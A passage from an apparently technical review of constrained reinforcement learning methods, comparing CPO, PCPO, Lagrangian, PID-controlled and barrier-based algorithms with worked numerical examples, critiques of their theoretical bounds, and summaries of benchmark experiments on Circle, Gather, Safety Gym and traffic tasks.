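| Task | Steps per episode | Steps per update | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
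| Point-Gather | 15 | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 100,000 | 0.2 |

The limits in Gather are strict. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 0.1 allows one bomb in ten episodes, on a map with eight bombs and two apples.

Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), which also follows the direction g − νb but learns the multiplier ν gradually. After each batch, PDO adds α(J_C − d) to ν, keeping it at or above zero. With the α of 0.01 used in the reported runs, a cost 10 above the limit raises ν by only 0.1 per update, whereas CPO calculates ν afresh each time. The two methods were otherwise the same, including the trust region and the line search. Achiam and colleagues also ran plain TRPO, which exceeded the limits, so the constraints ruled out the behaviour that earns the most reward.

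CPO kept the cost approximately within the limit on all five tasks. In the two point-mass tasks, the cost followed the limit almost exactly. PDO usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. On Ant-Circle, PDO's cost was acceptable until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply, faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 in the point-mass tasks kept PDO within the limit but could reduce its return substantially.

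This is good evidence that recalculating ν at every update avoids the lag. It is weaker evidence against learned multipliers in general, because the PDO baseline used a constant learning rate and Achiam and colleagues tried only two values, 0.001 and 0.01. The results are also averages over five random seeds in the point-mass tasks and ten in the others, so an average at the limit means that some runs are above it, unless every run matches it exactly.

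### Cost shaping

Most of these curves show C⁺ = C + Δ, which is larger than the true cost C. Achiam and colleagues constrained C⁺ to build in a safety margin in every task except Point-Gather, where episodes were too short. Δ is the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps, as predicted by a small network that learns during training. T was 5 for the point mass and 20 for the ant and the humanoid.

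Shaping smooths sparse costs and provides a signal for the cost gradient before a violation occurs. For example, a robot heading for a hazard zone three steps away has a true cost of zero, but its shaped cost is already positive.

The margin can be large. Suppose the ant leaves the strip for one step, and the network predicted this with certainty at each of the 20 steps before. The true cost is 1 and the shaped cost is 21. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 10 allows ten such excursions per episode if it applies to the true cost, but only about one every two episodes if it applies to the shaped cost. For Ant-Gather, Achiam and colleagues gave Δ a weight of only 0.01, which would add at most 0.2 to the cost of a bomb.

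The main comparison plots the return of the shaped cost C⁺ wherever the algorithms constrained it. Since Δ is never negative, the true cost is at or below the limit when the shaped cost is at the limit. These curves show how well CPO controls the shaped cost, but not how much true cost the agents incurred. PDO's spike on Ant-Circle is also in the shaped cost, part of which is predicted risk.

In a separate experiment that measured the true cost, mentioned in the previous section, shaping helped, though CPO came close to the limit without it. Lowering the limit d would also have added a margin, but the experiment did not test this simpler alternative, so it cannot separate the benefit of predicting danger from the benefit of a stricter limit.

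### Errors that the guarantee leaves out

CPO's worst-case bound on the cost accounts only for the change in the states visited. It assumes exact averages and an exact solution of the trust-region problem, but in practice CPO approximates both.

CPO estimates the cost return from a limited number of episodes per batch, about 200 full-length ones for Ant-Gather. If an episode has a cost of 1 with probability 0.2 and no cost otherwise, the estimate has a standard error of 0.028, or 14 per cent of the limit. For Point-Gather, with over 3,000 episodes per batch and a limit of 0.1, the same calculation gives about 5 per cent. The smaller error may partly explain why CPO followed the limit most closely in the point-mass tasks, though those tasks are also simpler.

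Noise also affects the direction of b. If the estimate in the two-weight example is off by 10 degrees, the step for c = −0.06 ends up about 0.03 over or under the limit, depending on the direction of the error. The line search cannot detect this because it checks the step against the same batch that produced the estimate.

Linearisation causes a different error, because the true surrogate cost is curved. Conjugate gradient adds another, because it only approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, a guide to a later method that avoids both approximations, lists them among CPO's sources of error. The line search does help with both, because its checks do not rely on either approximation.

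Errors in the length of the cost gradient b are harder to catch. Achiam and colleagues found that setting λ to 1 in generalised advantage estimation for the cost critic substantially overestimated this length for the ant and the humanoid, which led to unsafe steps. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 and chose 0.5, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

Overestimating the cost gradient can make CPO less safe when the cost is above the limit. In the example, let c = 0.10 and let the estimate of b be twice its true length. CPO chooses a step that it predicts will lower the cost by 0.10, but the true cost falls by only 0.05. The error is worse with c = 0.25, because CPO finds a step that appears to remove the whole violation and takes it instead of the recovery step. The true violation is then 0.125, compared with 0.05 after recovery. When the cost is below the limit, the same error makes CPO too cautious.

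### A cost critic that underestimates

If the estimate of b is too short, CPO can push a policy that is below the limit over it. Let c = −0.06 again, and let the estimate be (0.3, 0.4), half the true length. The TRPO step (0.2, 0) then appears to add 0.06 to the cost, bringing it exactly to the limit, so CPO takes the step. The step actually adds 0.12, and the true cost ends 0.06 over the limit.

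A critic could cause this kind of error by underestimating costs more in dangerous states than in safe ones, which shrinks the estimated difference between them and therefore shrinks b. An error that is the same in every state does little harm, because it largely cancels out of the advantages.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that cost critics routinely underestimate costs and that this is a key cause of constraint violations during training. They compared the critic's estimates with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly below the true costs for both CPO and PID Lagrangian, a method that adjusts a penalty coefficient during training.

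They begin by explaining that choosing a minimum turns random errors into a bias. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower of the two estimates averages 4.5, so the chosen action's true cost is, on average, higher than its estimate. In Q-learning, each update uses the lowest estimate among the next actions, so these errors carry over from state to state.

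This reasoning does not transfer directly to CPO, because CPO's cost critic estimates the current policy's cost and takes no minimum over actions. Gao and colleagues extend it to CPO with an argument from TD3, an off-policy algorithm. The extension assumes that the critic's average estimate is already no higher than the true cost for the policy that a perfect critic would have produced. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the measurements are more persuasive than the theory.

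*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation of cost in an off-policy method, which learns from stored data and uses a penalty coefficient. Whenever the coefficient is above zero, the policy directly minimises the critic's cost estimate, so the minimum argument fits better here. The remedy is to train several cost critics and use their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which raises the estimate where their estimates differ.

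### Remembering dangerous states

Gao and colleagues propose a different remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE). The algorithm stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between them. It then adds an extra cost to any new state that resembles the stored ones:

extra cost = √(Σ K(l)), with K(l) = 0.001/(l² + 0.001)

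The sum runs over the ten nearest stored states, and l is the distance to each. Before normalisation, the extra cost is about 3.2 for a state that coincides with all ten, about 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each, and about 0.1 at a distance of 1. The algorithm multiplies the extra cost by a factor β and adds the result to the cost that the constraint uses.

β rises when the critic underestimates costs and falls when it overestimates them, which keeps the correction from overshooting. The method measures this error as the gap between the critic's value and the discounted costs of sampled episodes. Each new β also includes a factor of γⁿ, where n is the number of updates. Gao and colleagues need this factor to prove that the critic's estimates converge to the true values, but it makes the correction fade even if the bias remains. At their γ of 0.99, the factor is below 0.01 after 460 updates.

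They also prove a worst-case bound on the cost, equal to CPO's bound minus I, the expected total of the extra costs. The proof calculates I on the states that the old policy visits, whereas the theorem defines it on the new policy's episodes. Even if the theorem holds as stated, its bound improves little on CPO's. At their settings the slack is still the 1,400ε_C of the previous section, so only a very large value of I would make the bound much tighter.

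The experiments are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues trained agents on four navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated safety tasks, and on four tasks in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. They ran each method with six seeds, for 10 million steps per run, with a cost limit of 25. Adding MICE to CPO or PID Lagrangian reduced violations and kept the return similar or improved it, except where the original method earned a higher return by exceeding the cost limit. On the running tasks, the average cost with MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The gap between the critic's estimates and the true costs also shrank to nearly zero.

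Two further comparisons suggest that the memory matters. The first replaced the extra cost with a constant safety margin of 3, 5 or 15. This lowered the return, and a margin of 5 led to more violations than a margin of 3. The second trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, a simple correction inspired by TD3. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and MICE stayed closer to the limit.

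Gao and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without a table of final values, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. Their listed settings for the CPO baseline do not include cost shaping, an older technique that, like MICE, adds a cost in states that tend to lead to danger. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the benefit cost shaping would have provided.

### When the world differs from the simulator

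Even exact estimates would apply only to the environment in which the agent trains. If the wheeled robot learns on a dry floor to pass a few centimetres from a hazard zone, the same actions may carry it into the zone on a wet floor, giving the unchanged policy a higher cost return.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) requires the constraint to hold in every environment in a chosen set around the training one, and judges the reward by the worst environment in that set. The worst environment for the reward may not be the worst for the constraint. For example, a robot might be slowest on a rough floor but most dangerous on a slippery one. Both worst cases can also change whenever the policy changes.

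Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), the algorithm by Sun and colleagues, uses gradient descent on the environment's transition probabilities to search for two worst cases, one for reward and one for safety. It then takes a TRPO step using data from the worst case for reward, and projects the resulting policy towards the constraint using data from the worst case for safety. Sun and colleagues took this projection from PCPO because CPO's update problem may have no solution when the current policy is over the limit.

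RCPO also bounds the worst-case violation, but its bound is even looser than CPO's. It contains a term that grows with 1/(1−γ)³ and the square root of the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the slack is at least 300,000, although the constrained quantity can never exceed 100. For robots with continuous controls, the number of actions is infinite, so the bound gives no limit.

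Sun and colleagues tested the method on three small problems with finite states and actions, running each algorithm five times. PCPO, trained without allowing for mismatch, violated the constraint in a gambling problem and on a grid of slippery ice, but RCPO met it in both. Every method met the constraint in the third problem, a chain of states.

On Point-Gather with Gaussian noise disturbing the environment, RCPO earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO, and its trained policy met the constraint. The paper does not report whether CPO broke the constraint under the noise, so this test supports RCPO's advantage in reward more clearly than any advantage in safety. RCPO's worst-case calculation also covers only the environments in the chosen set, so it does not cover a worn tyre if the designer considered only wet floors.

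## Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO)

CPO looks for a single step that satisfies the trust region and the cost constraint together, and it needs a separate recovery rule when no such step exists. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update into two stages. PCPO first takes a full TRPO step, as if there were no cost limit. If that step would put the predicted cost above the limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that meets the constraint. This second move is a projection, and the trust region does not restrict it. (A different, penalty-based method from *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) has the same abbreviation.)

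### A TRPO step and a projection

Let π_{k+½} be the intermediate policy after the first stage, and let D be some measure of the distance between policies. The two stages are:

π_{k+½}: maximise E[A(s,a)] subject to D̄ ≤ δ

π_{k+1}: minimise D(π, π_{k+½}) subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1−γ) ≤ d

The PCPO paper omits the factor 1/(1−γ) when it states the second problem but includes it in the proofs. The CUP paper also includes it when restating the problem. Without this factor, the update would understate a step's effect on the cost return 200-fold at γ = 0.995.

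PCPO then makes the same approximations as CPO: linear for reward and cost, quadratic for the divergence. In the notation of the previous section, the TRPO step is ηH⁻¹g, with η = √(2δ/q). The projection finds the x that minimises

½(x − ηH⁻¹g)ᵀL(x − ηH⁻¹g) subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0

The matrix L sets how the algorithm measures distance. The solution is a single formula:

x = ηH⁻¹g − max(0, (ηr + c)/(bᵀL⁻¹b)) · L⁻¹b

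The quantity ηr + c is the predicted violation after the TRPO step. If it is positive, PCPO subtracts just enough of L⁻¹b to bring the predicted cost back to the limit. Otherwise, PCPO keeps the TRPO step. PCPO doesn't need to solve a dual problem, and it uses the same formula whether or not the current policy is feasible.

Yang and colleagues consider two choices of L. With L = H, the projection changes the policy's behaviour as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. With L equal to the identity matrix, it changes the network's weights as little as possible, measured by Euclidean (L2) distance.

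*CAPSULE* criticizes PCPO for relying on second-order computation in both stages, which increases the computation required. PCPO does this only with the KL projection, which needs both H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, whereas the L2 projection needs only H⁻¹g. CPO also needs both, so PCPO requires at most slightly more computation than CPO.

### The policy with two weights again

In the earlier example, H is the identity matrix, so the two projections coincide. The trust region is a circle of radius 0.2, and the TRPO step is always (0.2, 0), which adds 0.12 to the cost. PCPO and CPO both keep this step when c is −0.25 or −0.15. They differ in the other four cases:

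| c | CPO's step | PCPO's step | CPO's change in reward | PCPO's change in reward | PCPO's quadratic KL (δ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | (0.189, −0.066) | (0.164, −0.048) | +0.189 | +0.164 | 0.015 |
| 0.10 | (0.079, −0.184) | (0.068, −0.176) | +0.079 | +0.068 | 0.018 |
| 0.19 | (−0.064, −0.189) | (0.014, −0.248) | −0.064 | +0.014 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | (−0.12, −0.16) | (−0.022, −0.296) | −0.120 | −0.022 | 0.044 |

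At c = −0.06, the TRPO step overshoots the limit by 0.06, so PCPO subtracts 0.06 × (0.6, 0.8), which moves the step to the nearest point on the cost boundary. The result gains 13 per cent less reward than CPO's step. It lies 0.171 from the start, and the trust region would have allowed PCPO to move further along the boundary and gain more. When PCPO's step lies inside the trust region, CPO's predicted gain is always at least as large, because CPO picks the best allowed step and PCPO's step is one of those allowed. *CSPO* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which PCPO has a simpler update but enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

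At c = 0.19 the comparison has reversed, and PCPO still gains a little reward while CPO loses some. At c = 0.25, CPO's recovery step loses 0.12 of reward and still leaves the policy 0.05 over the limit. PCPO loses only 0.022 and meets the linearised constraint in one update, because its step is about 1.5 times as long as the trust region allows, with a quadratic KL divergence of 0.044 against a limit of 0.02. With a single constraint, PCPO always has an update to take because it can leave the trust region.

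How far PCPO's step goes outside the trust region depends on the constraint violation c. The step has two perpendicular parts. One is the part of the TRPO step that has no effect on cost, with length 0.16. The other is perpendicular to the cost boundaries and has length |c|. PCPO therefore leaves the trust region as soon as c exceeds 0.12, and the second part's contribution to the divergence quadruples whenever c doubles. At c = 1, the divergence is 0.51, more than 25 times δ. CPO would spread the same cost reduction over five updates and collect new data after each one.

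A robot that drives through every hazard zone in its path early in training could have a violation of that size. Whether the long step helps depends on how accurate a linear prediction of cost is at that distance, and the trust region is meant to keep such predictions reliable. CPO's line search would at least recalculate the surrogate cost before accepting the step. PCPO, as published, has no line search, which Yang and colleagues present as an advantage.

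### Several constraints

For more than one constraint, Yang and colleagues propose alternating projections, which project the step onto each constraint in turn. One pass may not be enough. Suppose the example has a second cost, already at its limit, which rises whenever the second weight falls. With c = −0.06 for the first cost, the first projection moves the step from (0.2, 0) to (0.164, −0.048). The second projection restores the second weight, giving (0.164, 0), but this puts the first cost 0.038 over its limit again. Each further pass removes 36 per cent of the remaining excess, so the steps approach (0.1, 0), which satisfies both constraints.

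Here the algorithm converges because some step meets both constraints. If one constraint requires the first weight to rise by 0.1 and the other requires it to fall by 0.1, the projections go back and forth forever. PCPO's guarantee of an available update therefore does not cover conflicting constraints.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) presents SPACE, a successor to PCPO designed for cases where a baseline policy is available, such as one learned from a human driver. In every update, SPACE takes a TRPO step, then projects the policy towards the baseline and then onto the cost constraint. The paper's combined formula calculates both corrections from the TRPO step instead of calculating the second from the result of the first. In the example above, that formula would leave the second cost above its limit.

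### Bounds from feasible and infeasible starts

Theorem 3.1 covers the KL projection when the current policy is feasible. Its bounds on the fall in return and on the excess cost are the same as those in CPO's Propositions 1 and 2. Yang and colleagues only had to show that the projected policy still lies within the trust region. They used the fact that projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it further from any point already in the set. The current policy is in the feasible set, and the intermediate policy is within δ of the current policy. The projected policy is therefore also within δ of the current policy.

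The proof is approximate in two ways. The property above and the trust region use KL divergences with the two policies in opposite orders, and the proof swaps them because steps are small. It also assumes a convex feasible set. The surrogate constraint defines a convex set of action probabilities, but a neural network can represent only some of the policies in that set.

If the current policy is over the limit, it lies outside the feasible set and the argument fails. Theorem 3.2 handles this case by replacing δ with δ + c²/(2s), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b as before:

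J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ + c²/s) · γε_C/(1−γ)²

The proof uses an intermediate limit equal to the current policy's cost. The current policy is feasible under this looser limit, so projecting onto the set it defines keeps the divergence within δ, as in Theorem 3.1. In the quadratic approximation, tightening the limit to its true value adds c²/(2s) to the divergence. For c = 0.25 in the example, the resulting bound is 0.051 and the actual divergence is 0.044.

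Theorem 3.2 makes the same replacement in the bound on the return, but the proof of that bound has the same gap as CPO's Proposition 1. It leaves out any loss in surrogate reward when the update starts from an infeasible policy. A correct bound would also have to subtract this loss, which is 0.022 in the example. The bound on cost does not have this problem, and it also covers the case in which CPO would need a recovery step.

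In practice, both theorems give loose bounds. Yang and colleagues used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of CPO's setting. At γ = 0.995, the bound for a feasible start then lets the policy exceed the cost limit by up to about 560ε_C. If each step costs between 0 and 1, this bound allows every possible cost once ε_C exceeds about 0.36. The bound for an infeasible start is even looser.

### Where the two projections lead

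Theorem 4.1 concerns many updates instead of one. It simplifies the problem to a fixed, smooth objective with a fixed convex constraint set, and asks where PCPO stops. With the KL projection, it stops at a point on the boundary only if

g = αb, with α ≥ 0

At such a point, the reward and cost gradients point in the same direction, so to first order any step that raises reward also raises cost. This is the standard condition for a constrained optimum. With the L2 projection, the condition is instead H⁻¹g = αb. The two conditions generally differ, but they agree if H is a multiple of the identity matrix.

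Because of this difference, PCPO with the L2 projection can get stuck at a policy that could still be improved without raising the cost. Suppose the policy is exactly at its cost limit and b = (1, 1), so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the cost unchanged. Let H be diagonal with entries 1 and 1/9, so the second weight has a ninth of the first's effect on the divergence. If g = (9, 1), raising the first weight and lowering the second by the same amount would increase the reward without changing the cost. But H⁻¹g = (9, 9) is parallel to b, so PCPO with the L2 projection does not change the policy.

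If g = (3, 1) and δ = 0.02, the L2 projection gives the step (−0.141, 0.141), which lowers the predicted reward by 0.28. The KL projection gives (0.085, −0.085), which raises it by 0.17. This happens because the TRPO step takes into account that the second weight barely affects behaviour, but the L2 projection does not.

Theorem 4.1 also relates progress at each update to the singular values of H, which measure how strongly changing the weights in different directions affects behaviour. The KL version improves the objective if the smallest singular value exceeds Mη/2, where M is the limit on how quickly the objective's gradient can change. In a direction with a very small singular value, the trust region allows a change in the weights so large that the curvature of the objective can cancel the gain predicted from the gradient.

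For the L2 version, Yang and colleagues claim improvement whenever η is below 2/M and the largest singular value of H is at most 1. The example with g = (3, 1) contradicts this. There, the singular values of H are 1 and 1/9, and M can be arbitrarily small because a linear reward has no curvature, yet the reward falls. In the proof, they assume that H⁻¹ shrinks a quantity that it enlarges when the singular values of H are below 1. They later equate the largest singular value of H⁻¹ with the smallest of H, when it is the reciprocal. From that error they derive a limit on the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, which the theorem does not support, and they suggest choosing the projection by looking at these values during training.

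The later SPACE paper by Yang and colleagues gives a new analysis, which proves that step sizes exist for which SPACE comes within ε of a stationary point in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many updates. With the KL projection, the largest singular value has a negligible effect on the guaranteed progress. The guarantee for the L2 projection improves as the smallest singular value increases. This analysis also assumes convex constraint sets, but constraints on a neural network's weights may not form convex sets.

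*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) works entirely in weight space and does not use a trust region. It builds a local feasible set from sampled trajectories and safety measurements, and keeps steps short with a quadratic penalty on weight changes. The method is abbreviated SCPO but is unrelated to State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization.

### The original experiments

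Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on CPO's Circle and Gather tasks, each with the point mass and the ant, and on two traffic simulations. In Grid, the agent controls the traffic lights of a road network. It earns reward for throughput and must not keep a light red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, it steers a group of autonomous vehicles where lanes merge, and must not leave human drivers at low speed for more than 10 seconds. The traffic constraints concern fairness to drivers more than safety.

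| Task | Cost limit | Steps per update | Projection with lower cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50,000 | KL |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 50,000 | KL |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 100,000 | L2 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 100,000 | L2 |
| Grid | 0 | 10,000 | L2 |
| Bottleneck | 0 | 25,000 | L2 |

"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" compares PCPO mainly with CPO, running each algorithm five times per task. It also includes plain TRPO to show how much reward is available without a constraint, and tests primal-dual optimisation and a fixed penalty on the two point-mass tasks. Primal-dual optimisation had fluctuating costs, particularly on Point-Circle. The fixed penalty came close to the limit with slightly more reward, but finding a good coefficient took considerable work.

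PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and around 15 per cent more reward than earlier methods. For the same improvement in reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO on Point-Circle and 15 times less on Point-Gather. Its violation was about 85 per cent lower on Grid and 5.4 times lower on Bottleneck. The 3.5 figure cannot be a simple average of such ratios over six tasks, because these four alone would bring that average above 15.

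Yang and colleagues also use "violation" in an unusual sense, counting all cost, including cost within the limit. On Point-Circle, where the limit is 5, a policy that spends four steps per episode outside the safe strip satisfies the constraint but still adds four violations per episode to the total. An algorithm that stays far below the limit therefore scores better than one that stays just within it, although both satisfy the constraint.

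The experiments put CPO at a disadvantage in two ways. They did not use cost shaping, which gave CPO its safety margin in the original paper, and they used a δ of 0.0001 for all the algorithms, which restricts CPO's recovery much more than PCPO's. In the two-weight example, that δ lets CPO remove at most 0.014 of cost per update, so a violation of 0.25 would take 18 updates. PCPO would still remove it in one update, with a divergence over 300 times δ. Recovery matters most on Grid and Bottleneck, where the limit is zero and any policy with some cost exceeds it. PCPO's faster return to the limit is a real difference between the algorithms, but the experiments do not show how large it would be at the δ for which Achiam and colleagues tuned CPO.

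A separate test compared CPO with and without its line search at δ = 0.01. Without it, CPO reached the limit slightly faster, but its reward varied more from run to run, especially on Point-Circle. The speedup gives some support to the view that the line search slows CPO down.

### KL or L2 in practice

The KL projection gave steadier reward than the L2 projection on every task, as the analysis suggests. With the L2 projection, reward fluctuated on Point-Circle and both ant tasks. The L2 projection earned less reward than the KL projection on Point-Gather, but overtook it on Ant-Circle after about 2,250 updates.

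The L2 projection kept cumulative cost lower than the KL projection on the four larger tasks, probably because it does not need H⁻¹b. PCPO approximates this vector with ten conjugate gradient iterations, and the approximation is poor when the singular values of H differ widely. On Grid, the error was so large that PCPO with the KL projection incurred more cost than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. Twenty iterations gave a more accurate direction and a lower cost. Yang and colleagues state that PCPO was the only algorithm to learn policies within the limit on every task, but this cannot be true of the KL version on Grid with its standard settings.

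The KL projection did better under stricter constraints. With the limit set to zero and a smaller safe area, it was the only method to satisfy the constraint while earning the highest reward. The L2 version's cost varied widely on Point-Circle, and on Point-Gather it converged to a policy with low reward. In another test, the data was cut to 1 per cent, or 500 steps per update on the point-mass tasks. Reward and cost both fluctuated more, but PCPO still did better than CPO on both.

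The later SPACE experiments divided the tasks the same way, using the KL projection for Circle, Gather and a car-racing game, and the L2 projection for the traffic tasks, where it performed better. PCPO has no penalty coefficient to tune, but users still have to choose a projection, and there is no reliable rule for predicting which one will work on a new task. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared PCPO with CPO under more equal conditions, building both on the same TRPO implementation with the same network size and training procedure.

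## Lagrangian, barrier and switching methods

CPO and PCPO build the cost limit into the step. Several simpler methods instead change the objective and use an ordinary algorithm such as TRPO or PPO to compute the step. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch and uses clipping instead of a trust region. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (often 10 or 20 per cent) in the direction the objective favours, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. The simpler methods don't need the matrix H when they use PPO.

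### A penalty coefficient that changes during training

A Lagrangian method maximises J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ is the multiplier. After each batch it updates the multiplier by the rule that primal-dual optimisation used in the CPO experiments, with a learning rate K:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

Lagrangian methods increase the penalty weight on the cost while the cost is above its limit and decrease it while the cost is below. TRPO-Lagrangian alternates this update with a TRPO step on the penalised objective, and PPO-Lagrangian alternates it with PPO steps.

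A short calculation shows why the cost tends to oscillate. Suppose the limit is 25, K is 0.1, and each policy update changes the cost by 10(1 − λ). Pursuing reward then adds 10 per update and each unit of λ subtracts 10, so the cost would hold steady at λ = 1.

| Update | Measured cost | New λ | Change in cost that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | +10 |
| 2 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 2 | −10 |
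| 4 | 25 | 2 | −10 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 0 | +10 |
| 7 | 25 | 0 | +10 |

At update 4 the cost is back at the limit of 25, but λ is still 2 because it has added up the two earlier violations, so the cost keeps falling, to 15. By the time the cost returns to 25, λ is zero, and the cost goes on to exceed the limit again. A third of the policies exceed the limit by 10, but the cost rate would not show this because the average cost over the cycle is exactly 25.

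In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognise this rule as integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error. The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the weights behave like a mass on a damped spring. The damping comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions. The example above is linear, so it has no damping and cycles forever.

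### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the rule, which makes it a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is J_C − d, I is the running sum of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

The proportional term responds to the present violation. With K_P = 0.05 and K_I = 0.1, the costs in the example become 25, 35, 30, 22.5, 21.3, 24.4 and 26.6. The first overshoot is just as high, but the swings die out. With a proportional term alone, holding λ at 1 would require a permanent violation of 20, which the integral term removes.

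The derivative term can make λ positive before the cost reaches the limit. If the cost jumps from 5 to 15 and I is zero, then K_D = 0.1 gives λ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though the cost is still 10 below the limit.

Stooke and colleagues added the rule to PPO and trained robots in Safety Gym, from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Under the ordinary rule, the cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. On DoggoButton1, a proportional term damped the oscillations at each of four cost limits between 50 and 200.

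A higher K_I also reduced the oscillations on DoggoGoal2, but it lowered the return. In the individual updates examined on DoggoButton1, a high K_I made the multiplier swing between extremes, leaving many updates with little weight on reward. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations on DoggoGoal2 fell to the noise level once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high up to a K_I of about 0.1.

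They also added up how far the cost exceeded the limit at each update, so later safe policies could not cancel earlier violations. Proportional control reduced this total on all four tasks they tested, at every K_I below 0.1. Each result is an average over only four runs. On DoggoButton1, adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

The coefficients depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, the right values of λ and every K are ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. On PointGoal1, the learning curves were then nearly identical for reward scales of 0.1, 1 and 10.

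Later results are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On the paper's Car Goal task, PID control had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). In *CSPO*'s comparison, PID control earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all five locomotion tasks and far less on all four navigation tasks. Stooke and colleagues give good evidence that PID control damps oscillations, but whether it gives a better final policy seems to depend on the task and the tuning.

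*CSPO* proposes another remedy for the lag: adding α(J_C − d)/‖b‖² to the multiplier λ while the cost J_C exceeds the limit d. Here b is the cost gradient and α is between 0 and 1. For a violation of 10 and α = 0.3, this adds 3 if the gradient has length 1, but only 0.12 if it has length 5. A small increase is enough when the gradient is large, and a larger one could overshoot. The extra term disappears as soon as the cost is back within the limit, though λ itself still lags.

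### Carrying the multiplier over or recomputing it

CPO avoids this lag by recomputing its multiplier ν at every update. In the example, it would set ν to 1 at a cost of 25 and to 2 at a cost of 35. The larger value would bring the cost back down in one update if the trust region allows a change that large.

Carrying λ over between updates also helps correct persistent prediction errors. Suppose the true cost after each update is always 2 higher than CPO predicts. CPO then settles at 27, because each update is computed to bring the cost to the limit of 25 but the true cost ends up 2 higher. A Lagrangian method's λ would keep rising until the measured cost fell to 25. λ also averages out noise over many batches, whereas CPO's ν depends on the gradients from a single batch.

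Lagrangian methods have convergence proofs under certain assumptions, but Stooke and colleagues note that these proofs rely on changing λ more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect. In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues say that TRPO-Lagrangian has no theoretical guarantee of constraint satisfaction. The analysis of PID control does not provide such a guarantee, since it treats an idealised problem in continuous time and leaves the choice of coefficients open. Users must tune the starting λ and its learning rate, as well as K_P and K_D if they use PID control.

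### IPO: a barrier at the limit

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, replace the learned multiplier with a fixed function of the cost. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) maximises PPO's clipped objective plus a logarithmic barrier:

log(d − J_C)/t

The barrier falls to minus infinity as the cost J_C approaches the limit d. Its slope acts as a multiplier of 1/(t(d − J_C)), which depends only on the current cost and so cannot lag behind it. With d = 25 and t = 20, the multiplier is 0.0025 at a cost of 5, 0.05 at 24, and 5 at 24.99.

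The multiplier never reaches zero, so IPO keeps lowering the cost after the policy has met the constraint. Liu and colleagues showed this on Point-Gather with a loose limit of one bomb per episode. CPO raised the cost from about 0.8 for the untrained policy to about 1, while IPO lowered it to about 0.25. Both earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. When the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit, lowering the cost further sacrifices some reward.

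IPO's logarithm is undefined when the estimated cost is above the limit. The method therefore needs a feasible starting policy, and a noisy estimate can make it fail later even if the true cost is acceptable. The starting requirement is a practical problem in Liu and colleagues' main test on Point-Gather, where the limit was 0.1 and an untrained policy collects about 0.8 bombs. Their algorithm listing has no step for policies above the limit.

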